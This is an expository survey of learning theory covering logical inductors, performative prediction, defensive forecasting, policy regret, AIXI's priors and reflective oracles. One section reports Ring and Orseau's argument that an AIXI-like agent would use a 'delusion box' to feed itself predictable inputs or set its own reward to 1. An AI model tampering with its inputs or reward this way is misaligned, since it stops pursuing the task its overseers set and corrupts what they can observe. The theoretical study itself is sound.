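The inequality applies only to the limit of the daily prices. Forecasts taken from those prices on a fixed schedule fail on some computable sequence, just as computable approximations of M do.

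The limiting price of a sentence that the axioms can't settle is strictly between 0 and 1. If it were 0, a trader could buy one share for at most $0.50, another for at most $0.25, and so on. It would spend no more than $1 in total, but in some world the axioms don't rule out, it would own an unlimited number of shares worth $1 each. The consistency of Peano arithmetic is such a sentence, if the axioms are consistent. For any computable function f, however, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" goes to 1 as n grows.

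### Prices for statements about prices

The market's algorithm is a program, so sentences can refer to its prices. One such sentence is "the price of φₙ on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7". If a sequence of such sentences can be generated efficiently, the market's price on day n for the nth sentence approaches 1 when that sentence is true and 0 when it is false. The theorem does not cover cases where the price of φₙ is too close to either end of the interval, but the excluded margin can shrink to zero as n grows.

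The exception matters for sentences that contradict their own price. Applying the diagonal construction to the market gives a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.5. The price of χₙ on day n converges to 0.5. It is always exactly at 0.5 or slightly on the wrong side, but a continuous strategy can't react sharply enough to profit. With a threshold of 0.8, the price converges to 0.8.

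### Trust in future prices

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two ways in which a reasoner might rely on its later probabilities. In the weaker one, today's price of φₙ approaches today's expectation of its price on a later day f(n), so in the limit the market expects neither a rise nor a fall. This condition still allows absurd expectations. If the price is 0.5 today, and the market expects a later price of 0 if φₙ is true and 1 if it is false, the expected later price is still 0.5.

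The self-trust theorem excludes this. It requires several definitions.

- f(n) is a day later than n, and a program can compute it in a time polynomial in f(n).
- φₙ is an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, and pₙ and δₙ are efficiently computable sequences of rational numbers, with pₙ between 0 and 1 and δₙ above 0.
- 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- Iₙ measures whether the later price of φₙ exceeds pₙ. It is 0 if that price is at most pₙ, 1 if it is above pₙ + δₙ, and rises in a straight line in between.
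- Eₙ is the market's expected value on day n. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, it is the average of the prices of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", …, "X > (n − 1)/n".

The theorem states that

lim inf ( Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Iₙ] − pₙ · Eₙ[Iₙ] ) ≥ 0 as n → ∞.

So Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Iₙ] is at least pₙ · Eₙ[Iₙ], apart from an error that vanishes. If pₙ is 0.95 and Eₙ[Iₙ] is 0.2, then Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Iₙ] is at least about 0.19. Dividing by 0.2 shows, informally, that today's probability of φₙ is at least about 0.95 given that the market will later price φₙ above 0.95.

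The gradual rise in Iₙ is essential. Suppose φₙ is the sentence "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 0.5". Given the exact information that this price will be 0.5 or more, φₙ is false, so its probability today should be near zero, not 0.5. Iₙ lets today's market use the later price only with limited precision.

A consistent theory as strong as Peano arithmetic can't prove the corresponding statement about proofs, that whatever it proves is true. The probabilistic theorem avoids this obstacle, but if Eₙ[Iₙ] goes to zero, both sides of its inequality also go to zero, and the theorem gives no information about their ratio. The theorem also compares two days of a single market with one fixed algorithm, so it doesn't apply to the new prices if someone replaces the algorithm between day n and day f(n).

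### What the guarantee leaves open

The algorithm is far too slow to use, because every day it searches through lists of rational prices and checks each list against every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff's theory rather than to practical methods. They don't state a running time, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices.

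Even a faster algorithm would have no general, computable rate of convergence. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence φ and every ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. One could then decide whether a given φ is a theorem by searching simultaneously for a proof of φ and for a price of 1 − ε or less after the day computed for some ε. If φ isn't a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search eventually succeeds. But no program can decide this for every sentence of a theory that can describe all computations.

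A logical inductor also remains a logical inductor after any change to its prices on finitely many days. It could price every sentence at zero for the first trillion days and still satisfy the criterion. The criterion has no counterpart to the ln(1/w) bound on a Bayesian mixture's total error.

The prices also don't have to approach 1 for a general law as the theorem prover confirms more and more of its instances. The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed requiring that they do in 1964, but no computable method can always meet this requirement and also have coherent limiting probabilities.

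### Criticism and later work

A commenter on *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* says most of the criticisms amount to the complaint that every result is asymptotic, meaning it concerns only what happens eventually. The commenter replies that the same is true of much of theoretical computer science, and that the algorithm is an existence proof, not a practical method. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to rely on a particular price on a particular day.

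The criterion also doesn't determine a single set of probabilities. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* answers a question from Sam Eisenstat by showing that the average of two logical inductors may not be one. The first market is any logical inductor. The second includes traders with enough time to compute the first market's prices. Let φₙ be true exactly when the first market prices it below 0.5 on day n. The first market's price for φₙ approaches 0.5, while the second's approaches 1 when φₙ is true and 0 when it is false. An efficient trader can therefore exploit the average by buying φₙ when its price is near 0.75 and selling when it is near 0.25. By contrast, an equal Bayesian mixture of two predictors has regret of at most ln 2 nats relative to either one.

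*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) presents a competing market for logical statements and attributes "crucial limitations" to logical induction. Its proof also relies on an aggregate trader and on prices arbitrarily close to an equilibrium. One motivation is to let agents reflect beyond the computational limits of a particular theory.

A logical inductor doesn't choose actions or which sentences to consider first. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to repeated decisions, including bets on digits of π and games against other agents. In this theory, each hypothesis gives advice with a promised reward for following it. A rational agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose advice delivers the promised rewards. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests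 using logical inductors in games between programs that can read each other's code. Some of these programs cooperate only if they find a proof that the opponent will cooperate, whereas a logical inductor could supply a probability that the opponent will cooperate while the search continues.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes problems that better prices don't solve. In one example, an agent can take $5 or $10 and receives a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the $5. An agent that bases its choice on a logical inductor eventually takes the $10 almost always, and so misses the larger reward.

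## When predictions or actions change the sequence

If a navigation app recommends the fastest route to enough drivers, that route becomes congested and is no longer the fastest. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives this example of a self-defeating forecast. The bounds for Bayesian mixtures don't cover such cases, because they assume passive prediction, in which forecasts don't affect the sequence. Agents face a further problem, because they see the results of only the actions they take.

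### Events with no correct forecast, or several

Let g(p) be the probability of an event when the published forecast is p. The forecast is correct if g(p) = p.

| Probability of the event after a forecast of p | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| 1 − p | 0.5 |
| 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | None |
| 0.1 if p is below 0.2, otherwise 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| 0.3 + 0.5p | 0.6 |

In the first two rows the forecast is self-defeating, because a higher forecast makes the event less likely. In the last two it is self-fulfilling. The third row could describe a bank that charges a higher interest rate to borrowers whose forecast risk of default is 20% or more. The higher rate makes default more likely, so a forecast of either 10% or 30% would be correct.

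*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts a long debate among economists about whether this makes social events unpredictable. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public forecasts can defeat themselves. Herbert Simon replied with fixed-point theorems in 1954, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. If g is continuous, a correct forecast always exists, because g(p) − p is at least 0 at p = 0 and at most 0 at p = 1, so it equals 0 somewhere. This argument fails for the second row only because g jumps at 0.5.

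A sequence that reacts to a mixture's forecasts still has a source. If the mixture forecasts q after some string, the next symbol is 1 with probability g(q) under the source. In the second row, every forecast is off by at least 0.5, so the squared error, summed over the two symbols, is at least 0.5 in every round. For a source with prior weight 1/1024, the bound limits the total error to 6.93, but the total would exceed that after 14 rounds. The source therefore can't be among the hypotheses, whatever they are, so realizability fails.

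Feedback also changes which forecast a loss function rewards. In the fourth row, the expected squared loss of a forecast p is 0.3 − 0.1p. The correct forecast of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24, while a forecast of 1 has a lower expected loss of 0.20, even though the event then happens only 80% of the time. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that proper losses, which reward true probabilities when forecasts don't affect outcomes, generally fail to do so when they do.

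### Stable and optimal forecasts

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two goals for a predictor that affects its own data. A predictor is performatively stable if no alternative has a lower expected loss on the data that the predictor produces. It is performatively optimal if no alternative would have a lower expected loss when each is evaluated on the data that it would itself produce.

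The paper's example is a coin whose bias depends on a feature X, which is 1 or −1, and on the forecast. The forecast is 1/2 + θX, where the predictor chooses θ. The true probability of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where ε measures the strength of the feedback. Under squared loss, the stable choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal choice is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both 0.2, the values for X = 1 are as follows.

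| Choice | Forecast for heads | True probability | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast is wrong by almost 0.07, but it pushes the coin towards heads and so makes it easier to predict.

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining on the latest observations. In this example, a predictor that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.7, then 0.74, then 0.748, approaching the stable forecast of 0.75. Each retraining multiplies its distance from 0.75 by 0.2.

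Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if ε < γ/β, where the three numbers have the following meanings.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If two models' parameters differ by d, the distributions they produce differ by at most εd in earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters change.
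- β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

The proof shows that retraining any two models multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same stable point from any starting model. For squared loss and a single forecast, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. If a forecast of p makes the event's probability 1 − p, the sensitivity ε is 1, and retraining alternates forever between forecasts such as 0.9 and 0.1, although 0.5 would be correct. If the probability is instead 0.9 − 0.8p, the sensitivity is 0.8 and retraining converges to 0.5.

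Suppose an event happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Then no forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. The optimal forecast is 0.5, with a squared loss of 0.25, even though the event never happens after this forecast.

When developers have only a sample, feedback can also distort their estimate of a predictor's accuracy. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose predictions affect both existing and potential users. In the worst case, the predictions make themselves true among existing users but false in the wider population, so the predictor's accuracy on the sample overstates its accuracy in that population. Their bounds imply a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

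### Defensive forecasting

A forecaster can still guarantee something on every sequence, even if an adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes a game with a gambler who tries to expose bad forecasts. In each round, the gambler announces a continuous function S, where S(p) is the number of shares to buy if the forecast is p. A share is worth $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The forecaster then announces p, the outcome y follows, and the gambler gains S(p)(y − p).

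The forecaster can prevent any gain by following three rules:

1. If S(p) = 0 for some p, forecast that p. The gambler makes no bet.
2. If S is always positive, forecast 1. The gambler pays $1 for shares worth at most $1.
3. If S is always negative, forecast 0. The gambler sells for nothing shares that can't be worth less than nothing.

Since S is continuous, one of the three cases always applies. Logical induction sets prices by the same principle, but it prices many sentences at once, so it requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

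Vovk and colleagues turn this into a forecasting method by choosing a gambler who bets based on past errors. Their simplified rule, K29, looks for a forecast p at which the errors of earlier forecasts close to p cancel out. They tested it on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. When the zeros began, K29 lowered its forecast fairly quickly. A forecaster relying on the overall share of ones adapts far more slowly, because that share is still about 0.25 at the end of the zeros. When the ones began, K29's forecast rose but paused near 0.5.

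*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives a bound for a version of this method. For any function f with values between 0 and 1 and a slope never steeper than 1, the sum of f(p)(y − p) over T rounds is between −√(2T) and √(2T), where p is the forecast and y is the outcome. Over a million rounds, the sum is within about 1,414 of zero, or 0.14% of the number of rounds. The bound holds whether or not the outcomes depend on the forecasts.

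K29's guarantee covers only continuous tests, so it is consistent with the proof that no forecaster without random draws is calibrated on every sequence. If the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, K29's forecasts approach 0.5 and no continuous test can detect the errors. The same is true of a logical inductor's prices for sentences that contradict their own price. Perdomo and Recht achieve ordinary calibration by randomly rounding each forecast to one of the two nearest values on a grid, provided that the outcome doesn't depend on the rounding.

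*Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) extends the method to experts whose advice depends continuously on the learner's own forecast. The guarantees still concern only the chosen test. For example, Perdomo and Recht show that repeating the previous bit as the forecast makes the average forecast match the average outcome to within 1/T after T rounds. On the sequence 010101…, this rule passes that test but is wrong in every round after the first.

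### Why calibration need not mean good outcomes

Perdomo uses these methods to answer Morgenstern's question. In his setting, each person has features x, the predictor announces a prediction p, and the outcome y can depend on x and p in any way, even discontinuously. A test is a function c(x, p), and the predictor passes if the average of c(x, p)(p − y) is close to zero. The method runs a defensive forecaster for n rounds and records the rule it uses in each round. The final predictor picks one of these n rules at random for each new person.

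With a million observations and 100 tests that are continuous in p and have values between −1 and 1, Perdomo's bound on the average is about 0.022, and with 99% probability it holds for all the tests. Forecasts can therefore be calibrated even when they affect the outcomes. But the method finds stable predictors, which may be far from optimal.

In Perdomo's example, an event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. Choosing at random between 0.5 and a slightly higher number passes every continuous test as closely as desired, because the errors after the two forecasts nearly cancel. But this calibrated predictor keeps the event's probability near 0.5, so its expected squared loss is about 0.25, the highest that any constant forecast can have. Always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 is optimal, with an expected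 squared loss of only 0.01, because the outcome is then almost certain to match the forecast.

Choosing the forecast with the lowest expected loss can be even worse for the people concerned, because neither calibration nor accuracy measures the harm to them. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of dying with treatment and a 95% chance without it, and doctors treat only patients whose forecast risk is below 90%. Forecasts of 50% and 95% would both be correct, because the forecast determines whether the patient is treated. Their expected squared losses are 0.25 and about 0.05, so a predictor that minimises its loss would forecast 95% and the patient would go without treatment.

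### Regret when the sequence reacts

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that when the adversary reacts, standard regret compares the player with an impossible situation. In that situation, the adversary responds to the actions the player actually took, but the player incurs the losses of different actions.

Against an adaptive adversary, a player can get low regret by making every action equally bad. Suppose that after one particular action, the adversary always gives every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A player who repeats that action loses 1 in nearly every round, but every other action has the same loss in those rounds, so the regret stays below a constant. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that standard regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary.

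Arora and colleagues replace standard regret with policy regret, which is the player's expected loss minus the loss the player would have had by taking the best fixed action from the start, with the adversary reacting to that action. In the bank-run example, an expert who forecast calm would get credit for preventing the run, because the run would not have happened if the player had followed that forecast.

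No player can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. Suppose a player chooses between actions A and B with equal probability in the first round, and neither action causes a loss in that round. If the player chose A, the adversary makes it lose 1 in every later round, whichever action it takes. Otherwise, the player never loses anything. The expected loss over 1,000 rounds is 499.5, and this is also the expected policy regret, because always playing B would have lost nothing. The standard regret is zero, because A and B have equal losses in every round.

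A guarantee is possible if the adversary remembers only the last m actions. A cost for switching between actions is an example with m = 1. Arora and colleagues divide the game into blocks of τ rounds, with τ greater than m, and repeat one action throughout each block. After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary can react only to the repeated action, so the losses match those of always playing it. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) after J rounds, its policy regret over T rounds is at most

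τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For EXP3, a form of exponential weights for players who see only the loss of the action they took, R(J) grows like √J, and the best block length gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). With two actions, m = 1, a million rounds and blocks of 47, the policy regret bound is about 42,700. The bound on EXP3's standard regret is about 3,100.

### AIXI and the actions it never tries

An agent interacts with its environment in cycles. It takes an action a, then receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In 2000, Hutter proposed an agent called AIXI that plans with a Solomonoff-style mixture over environments,

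ξ(e ‖ a) = Σ_ν w(ν) ν(e ‖ a),

where ν(e ‖ a) is the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e when the agent takes the actions a. The sum covers all lower semicomputable environments. AIXI follows a policy, a rule from histories to actions, that maximises the expected total of future rewards under ξ. Discount factors reduce the weight of distant rewards so that the total is finite.

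Actions are inputs in this formula, so AIXI's weights change only when percepts arrive. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) shows why this matters for sequence models that imitate people. Suppose a model has learned from an expert who knows which of two boxes contains a prize and always opens that one. If the model opens a box at random and treats its own choice as evidence, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize there, although the true probability is one half.

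AIXI's forecasts converge for the actions it takes, by much the same argument as for passive prediction. It also learns the true value of its own policy, but it may not learn the value of actions it never tries. For example, suppose that pressing button A gives a reward of 0.5 in every round. AIXI's prior assigns a 40% chance that pressing button B brings a reward of 1 forever, and a 60% chance that it ends all rewards. B's expected reward is therefore 0.4 per round, so AIXI always presses A. It predicts A's rewards perfectly but gets no evidence about B.

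Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a "dogmatic" prior that can trap AIXI into following almost any computable policy.

1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first departure from π, it gives no reward ever again.
2. Replace ξ with the mixture ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. It is still universal, because it gives every environment a positive weight.
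3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same forecasts, so no percept changes their relative weights. The weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε).
4. Departing from π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its value is at most ε/(1 + ε). If π promises more than ε under ξ, the agent follows π.

In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and π gets only every third bit right. With this prior, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while guessing at random would get half. For ε = 0.01, ξ′ still gives every sequence of percepts at least 1/200 of its probability under ξ. In passive prediction of a deterministic sequence, this change would add fewer than eight to the bound on wrong guesses, but an agent's loss can continue forever.

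Leike and Hutter's "indifference" prior scrambles an agent's actions with m random bits, so every policy has the same expected reward if only the first m rounds count. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel" prior, which stops AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, from taking any action.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is too, including one that always does nothing. Suppose a rival to some policy π were at least as good as π in every environment and better in one. The two must then take different actions after some shared history. A computable environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption.

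Pareto optimality rules out some predictors in Hutter's passive setting. If the hypotheses are coins with biases 0.3 and 0.7, always forecasting 0.9 is worse under both hypotheses than always forecasting 0.7. The proof for agents depends on environments that penalize an action regardless of what it reveals about the agent's forecasts.

Another measure, Legg–Hutter intelligence, averages a policy's value over all environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But if AIXI has an unsuitable prior, its score under a different prior can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Under some priors, a policy that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

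Strong asymptotic optimality requires an agent's expected reward to approach the best possible over time, and no agent achieves this in every computable environment. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average shortfall go to zero. AIXI does not achieve even the weak form, but Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does, by adding periods of exploration. Other agents explore by Thompson sampling, which means drawing an environment at random according to the current weights and acting as if it were true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI's bad priors. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds occasional random actions to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts the values of its own actions, and obtains a weaker guarantee, which allows a shortfall that depends on the exploration rate. It also finds unjustified assumptions in the earlier proof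 that Self-AIXI is optimal.

Exploration can do permanent harm, which these theorems do not take into account. In the example with two buttons, an agent that tries B may lose every future reward. It then counts as asymptotically optimal, because nothing it could do afterwards would earn more. Leike and Hutter therefore doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion. This problem does not arise in some smaller classes, such as Markov decision processes in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes. In these classes, a Bayesian agent that takes an increasingly distant future into account approaches the best possible reward.

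### Agents that make their inputs predictable

A performatively optimal forecaster may steer events towards outcomes that are easy to predict. An agent rewarded for correct predictions can do this more directly. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered an agent modelled on AIXI that earns a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next input. Its environment contains a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets the agent replace its inputs with others of its choice.

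They argue that the agent will use the box. Learning the true environment in detail may require many errors, up to about its complexity in bits. Learning only that a box exists requires fewer, because the set of all environments with a box has more prior weight than the true one alone. If the first takes 1,000 errors and the second 20, the agent can program the box after 20 errors to produce endless zeros and predict perfectly from then on. The bound on prediction errors still holds, but the agent now observes only the box's zeros instead of the world.

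An agent that maximises reward would also use the box, to set its reward to 1. If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, Ring and Orseau's argument applies once it considers the box more than two-thirds likely to exist. A knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to eliminate as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, would not use the box consistently, because it learns nothing about the outside world from inputs it wrote itself.

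Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than theorems. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also describes them as incomplete proofs, and proposes a remedy in which the agent calculates its utility from a learned model of the world instead of directly from its inputs.

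## Predictors that must predict themselves

A trading program may have to forecast prices in a market where other programs are forecasting its trades. The program's own computation is then part of the source it is predicting, and the bounds for Bayesian mixtures usually don't apply.

1. The proofs require the source to be among the hypotheses, or close to one of them.
2. If the sequence depends on what the predictor computes, any program that computes the source's probabilities has to reproduce the predictor's computation.
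3. A predictor that averages many hypotheses is usually harder to compute than any one of them.
4. So the source is usually not among the hypotheses.

Solomonoff's predictor M illustrates step 3. A program can approximate each of M's hypotheses from below, but not M's forecasts. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, AIXI is not even limit-computable, and a version that only has to choose nearly optimal actions is limit-computable but can't be approximated from below. AIXI therefore doesn't consider environments that contain a second AIXI. Small mixtures have a similar problem. If a predictor averages 1,024 programs that each take up to a second per forecast, simulating the predictor may take 1,024 seconds per forecast, far above the one-second limit on each program.

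### Two players who predict each other

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and have Bayesian beliefs about one another's strategies. They proved that play approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone, if the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. Beliefs contain a grain of truth when each player gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. But a rational opponent uses a best response to its own beliefs, so the players need a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

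*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains a best response to any beliefs about which of them the opponent is using. Suppose two cooperating players get 3 points each, two defecting players get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0. Each strategy in the class cooperates up to some round and then defects forever, or starts defecting earlier if the opponent does. A player who expects the opponent to start defecting in round 100 does best to start in round 99, and this strategy is also in the class. The result covers only this one game, whose payoffs the players know.

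In most games, adding the missing strategies one at a time leads to an endless loop, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes in general terms. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the coins match, player 2 if they differ. The loop starts like this, with weights chosen for illustration.

| Step | Player | Belief about the opponent | Best response |
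|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | Always heads | Always heads |
| 2 | Player 2 | Always heads | Always tails |
| 3 | Player 1 | Always heads (0.6) or always tails (0.4) | Heads, then copy player 2's first coin |
| 4 | Player 2 | Always heads (0.4) or the strategy from step 3 (0.6) | Tails, heads, then the opposite of player 1's second coin |

Player 1's list doesn't contain the strategy from step 4. Adding it would change player 1's beliefs and therefore its best response, which player 2 would then have to add to its own list.

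No list can solve the problem if both players' strategies are deterministic. If each player gave positive weight to the other's strategy, then by merging of opinions each would eventually predict the other's coins almost perfectly. Both would then win almost every round, which is impossible because only one player can win a round.

The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give each strategy a positive weight. John Nachbar (1997) and Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) proved further impossibility results. According to Wyeth and colleagues, researchers took 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper to find the first non-trivial class with a grain of truth.

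### Applying Solomonoff's predictor to actions

A single agent faces the same difficulty when it models its own behaviour. AIXI doesn't try to, because its hypotheses treat actions as external inputs. The most direct alternative is to apply M to the whole history, so the same hypotheses must explain both actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It predicts each percept using M's conditional probability given the history and the current action, and plans to maximise expected reward under these predictions.

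Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than M's hypotheses, so realizability fails. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. In their test environment, actions and percepts are single bits, and each percept copies the action before it. Lattimore and colleagues' theorem on selected bits implies that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct percept doesn't converge to 1. It falls short by at least a fixed amount infinitely often, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts goes to zero. For example, giving the correct percept a probability of 99% a thousand times multiplies the probability of the whole sequence by about 0.00004.

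AIXI doesn't have this problem. The copying environment is one of its hypotheses, so its mixture assigns the correct percepts a probability of at least that hypothesis's prior weight, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that converts every hypothesis about the joint history into an environment and updates the weights only on percepts. This mixture dominates AIXI's, so it can't fail on the copying environment either.

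Normalising M also helps, because the normalised version's probability for the correct percept converges to 1 in every deterministic environment among AIXI's hypotheses, whatever the sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to random environments, but leave the question open.

They also leave open whether joint AIXI's own actions would ever cause the failure. The harmful action sequences are not computable, and the agent may never produce one. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, July 2025) still described the question as unanswered.

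### Reflective oracles

The problem disappears if the hypotheses can query an oracle whose answers already take the hypotheses' own behaviour into account. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, proves that such an oracle can exist without contradiction. A query consists of a program, an input and a number p. The program may toss coins and may itself query the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

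The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above p = 0.5, then outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle says yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were above 0.5, the oracle would always answer yes, and the program would never output 1. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would always answer no, and the program would always output 1. The only consistent value is r = 0.5. With p = 0.8 instead, r is 0.2 and the program outputs 1 with probability 0.8. A logical inductor's price for a sentence with this threshold also settles at 0.8.

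A program can use the oracle to find a probability to any precision by repeatedly halving an interval. Ten queries locate it within 0.001. A random answer does no harm, because it can occur only when the queried p exactly equals the probability sought. No program can detect that it has reached the exact number, so none can use that fact to contradict the oracle.

The existence proof looks for a set of answers that is consistent with the programs' behaviour.

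1. Give every query a provisional probability of a yes. Give every state of every program, including the contents of its memory, a provisional probability of eventually outputting 1.
2. Revise the states. A program that has halted with output 1 gets 1, and one that has halted with output 0 gets 0. A program about to query the oracle gets the average of the values for the two states that may follow, weighted by the provisional probabilities of yes and no. Other states get the value of the next state, or an average if the program tosses a coin.
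3. Revise the queries. The probability of a yes becomes 1 if the program's provisional value is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, any probability from 0 to 1 is allowed.
4. If some assignment is among its own permitted revisions, its query probabilities define a reflective oracle. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinitely many dimensions, shows that one exists.

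Step 3 would fail if the probability jumped from 0 to 1, and there might then be no fixed point, just as no forecast is correct for an event that happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5. Allowing all the values in between avoids this problem.

If a program runs forever without output, step 2 requires only that its successive states have consistent values, and these can be any number. The oracle can therefore treat the program as if it had produced an output. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may act as though the probability of a 1 were anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle thus turns every semimeasure into an ordinary probability measure.

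The conditions don't determine a unique oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself with p = 0.5 and outputs 1 after a yes and 0 after a no. The oracle can always answer yes, always answer no, or decide by a fair coin toss, and still satisfy the conditions.

In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, whereas a fixed-point theorem alone gives no method for finding one. Wyeth and colleagues extend this result to programs with more than two output symbols. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a version of AIXI that uses a limit-computable reflective oracle is easier to approximate than the original AIXI has been shown to be.

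### A class that contains its own best responses

Wyeth and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that programs with a given reflective oracle can compute. It includes every computable strategy. They need three constructions to show that the class also contains the best responses to beliefs about it.

The first combines a program for the game with programs for the other players' strategies. The resulting program can compute, to any precision, the probabilities of the environment that one player faces.

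The second finds a best response to an environment. A program can approximate the expected reward of each action, but if two actions are equally good, no finite precision will reveal this. Let V(a) and V(b) be the values of actions a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming the best possible play afterwards. The player queries the oracle, with p = 1/2, about an auxiliary program that outputs 1 with probability

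½ (V(a) − V(b) + 1).

If V(a) is 0.7 and V(b) is 0.5, this probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the player takes action a. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but both actions are optimal.

The third construction is a strategy in the class that dominates all the others, so it can serve as a Bayesian prediction of an unknown opponent. A mixture's forecast is a ratio of two probabilities. With weights such as 2^(−K), a program with the oracle can approximate both probabilities from below, but this isn't enough to approximate their ratio from below. Wyeth and colleagues avoid the problem with a program Q that can read its own description, which a standard theorem of computability allows. Q uses the oracle to find the probability that the completed version of Q gives to the past, and divides by that probability instead of the mixture's. The completed version gives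 any behaviour at least the probability that each strategy gives it, multiplied by that strategy's prior weight.

With these constructions, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to any computable game that the players know and repeat forever, if each player can see the others' actions. If every player predicts the others with the dominant strategy and plays a best response, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the players can avoid the earlier contradiction because a player whose two actions are equally good may choose at random.

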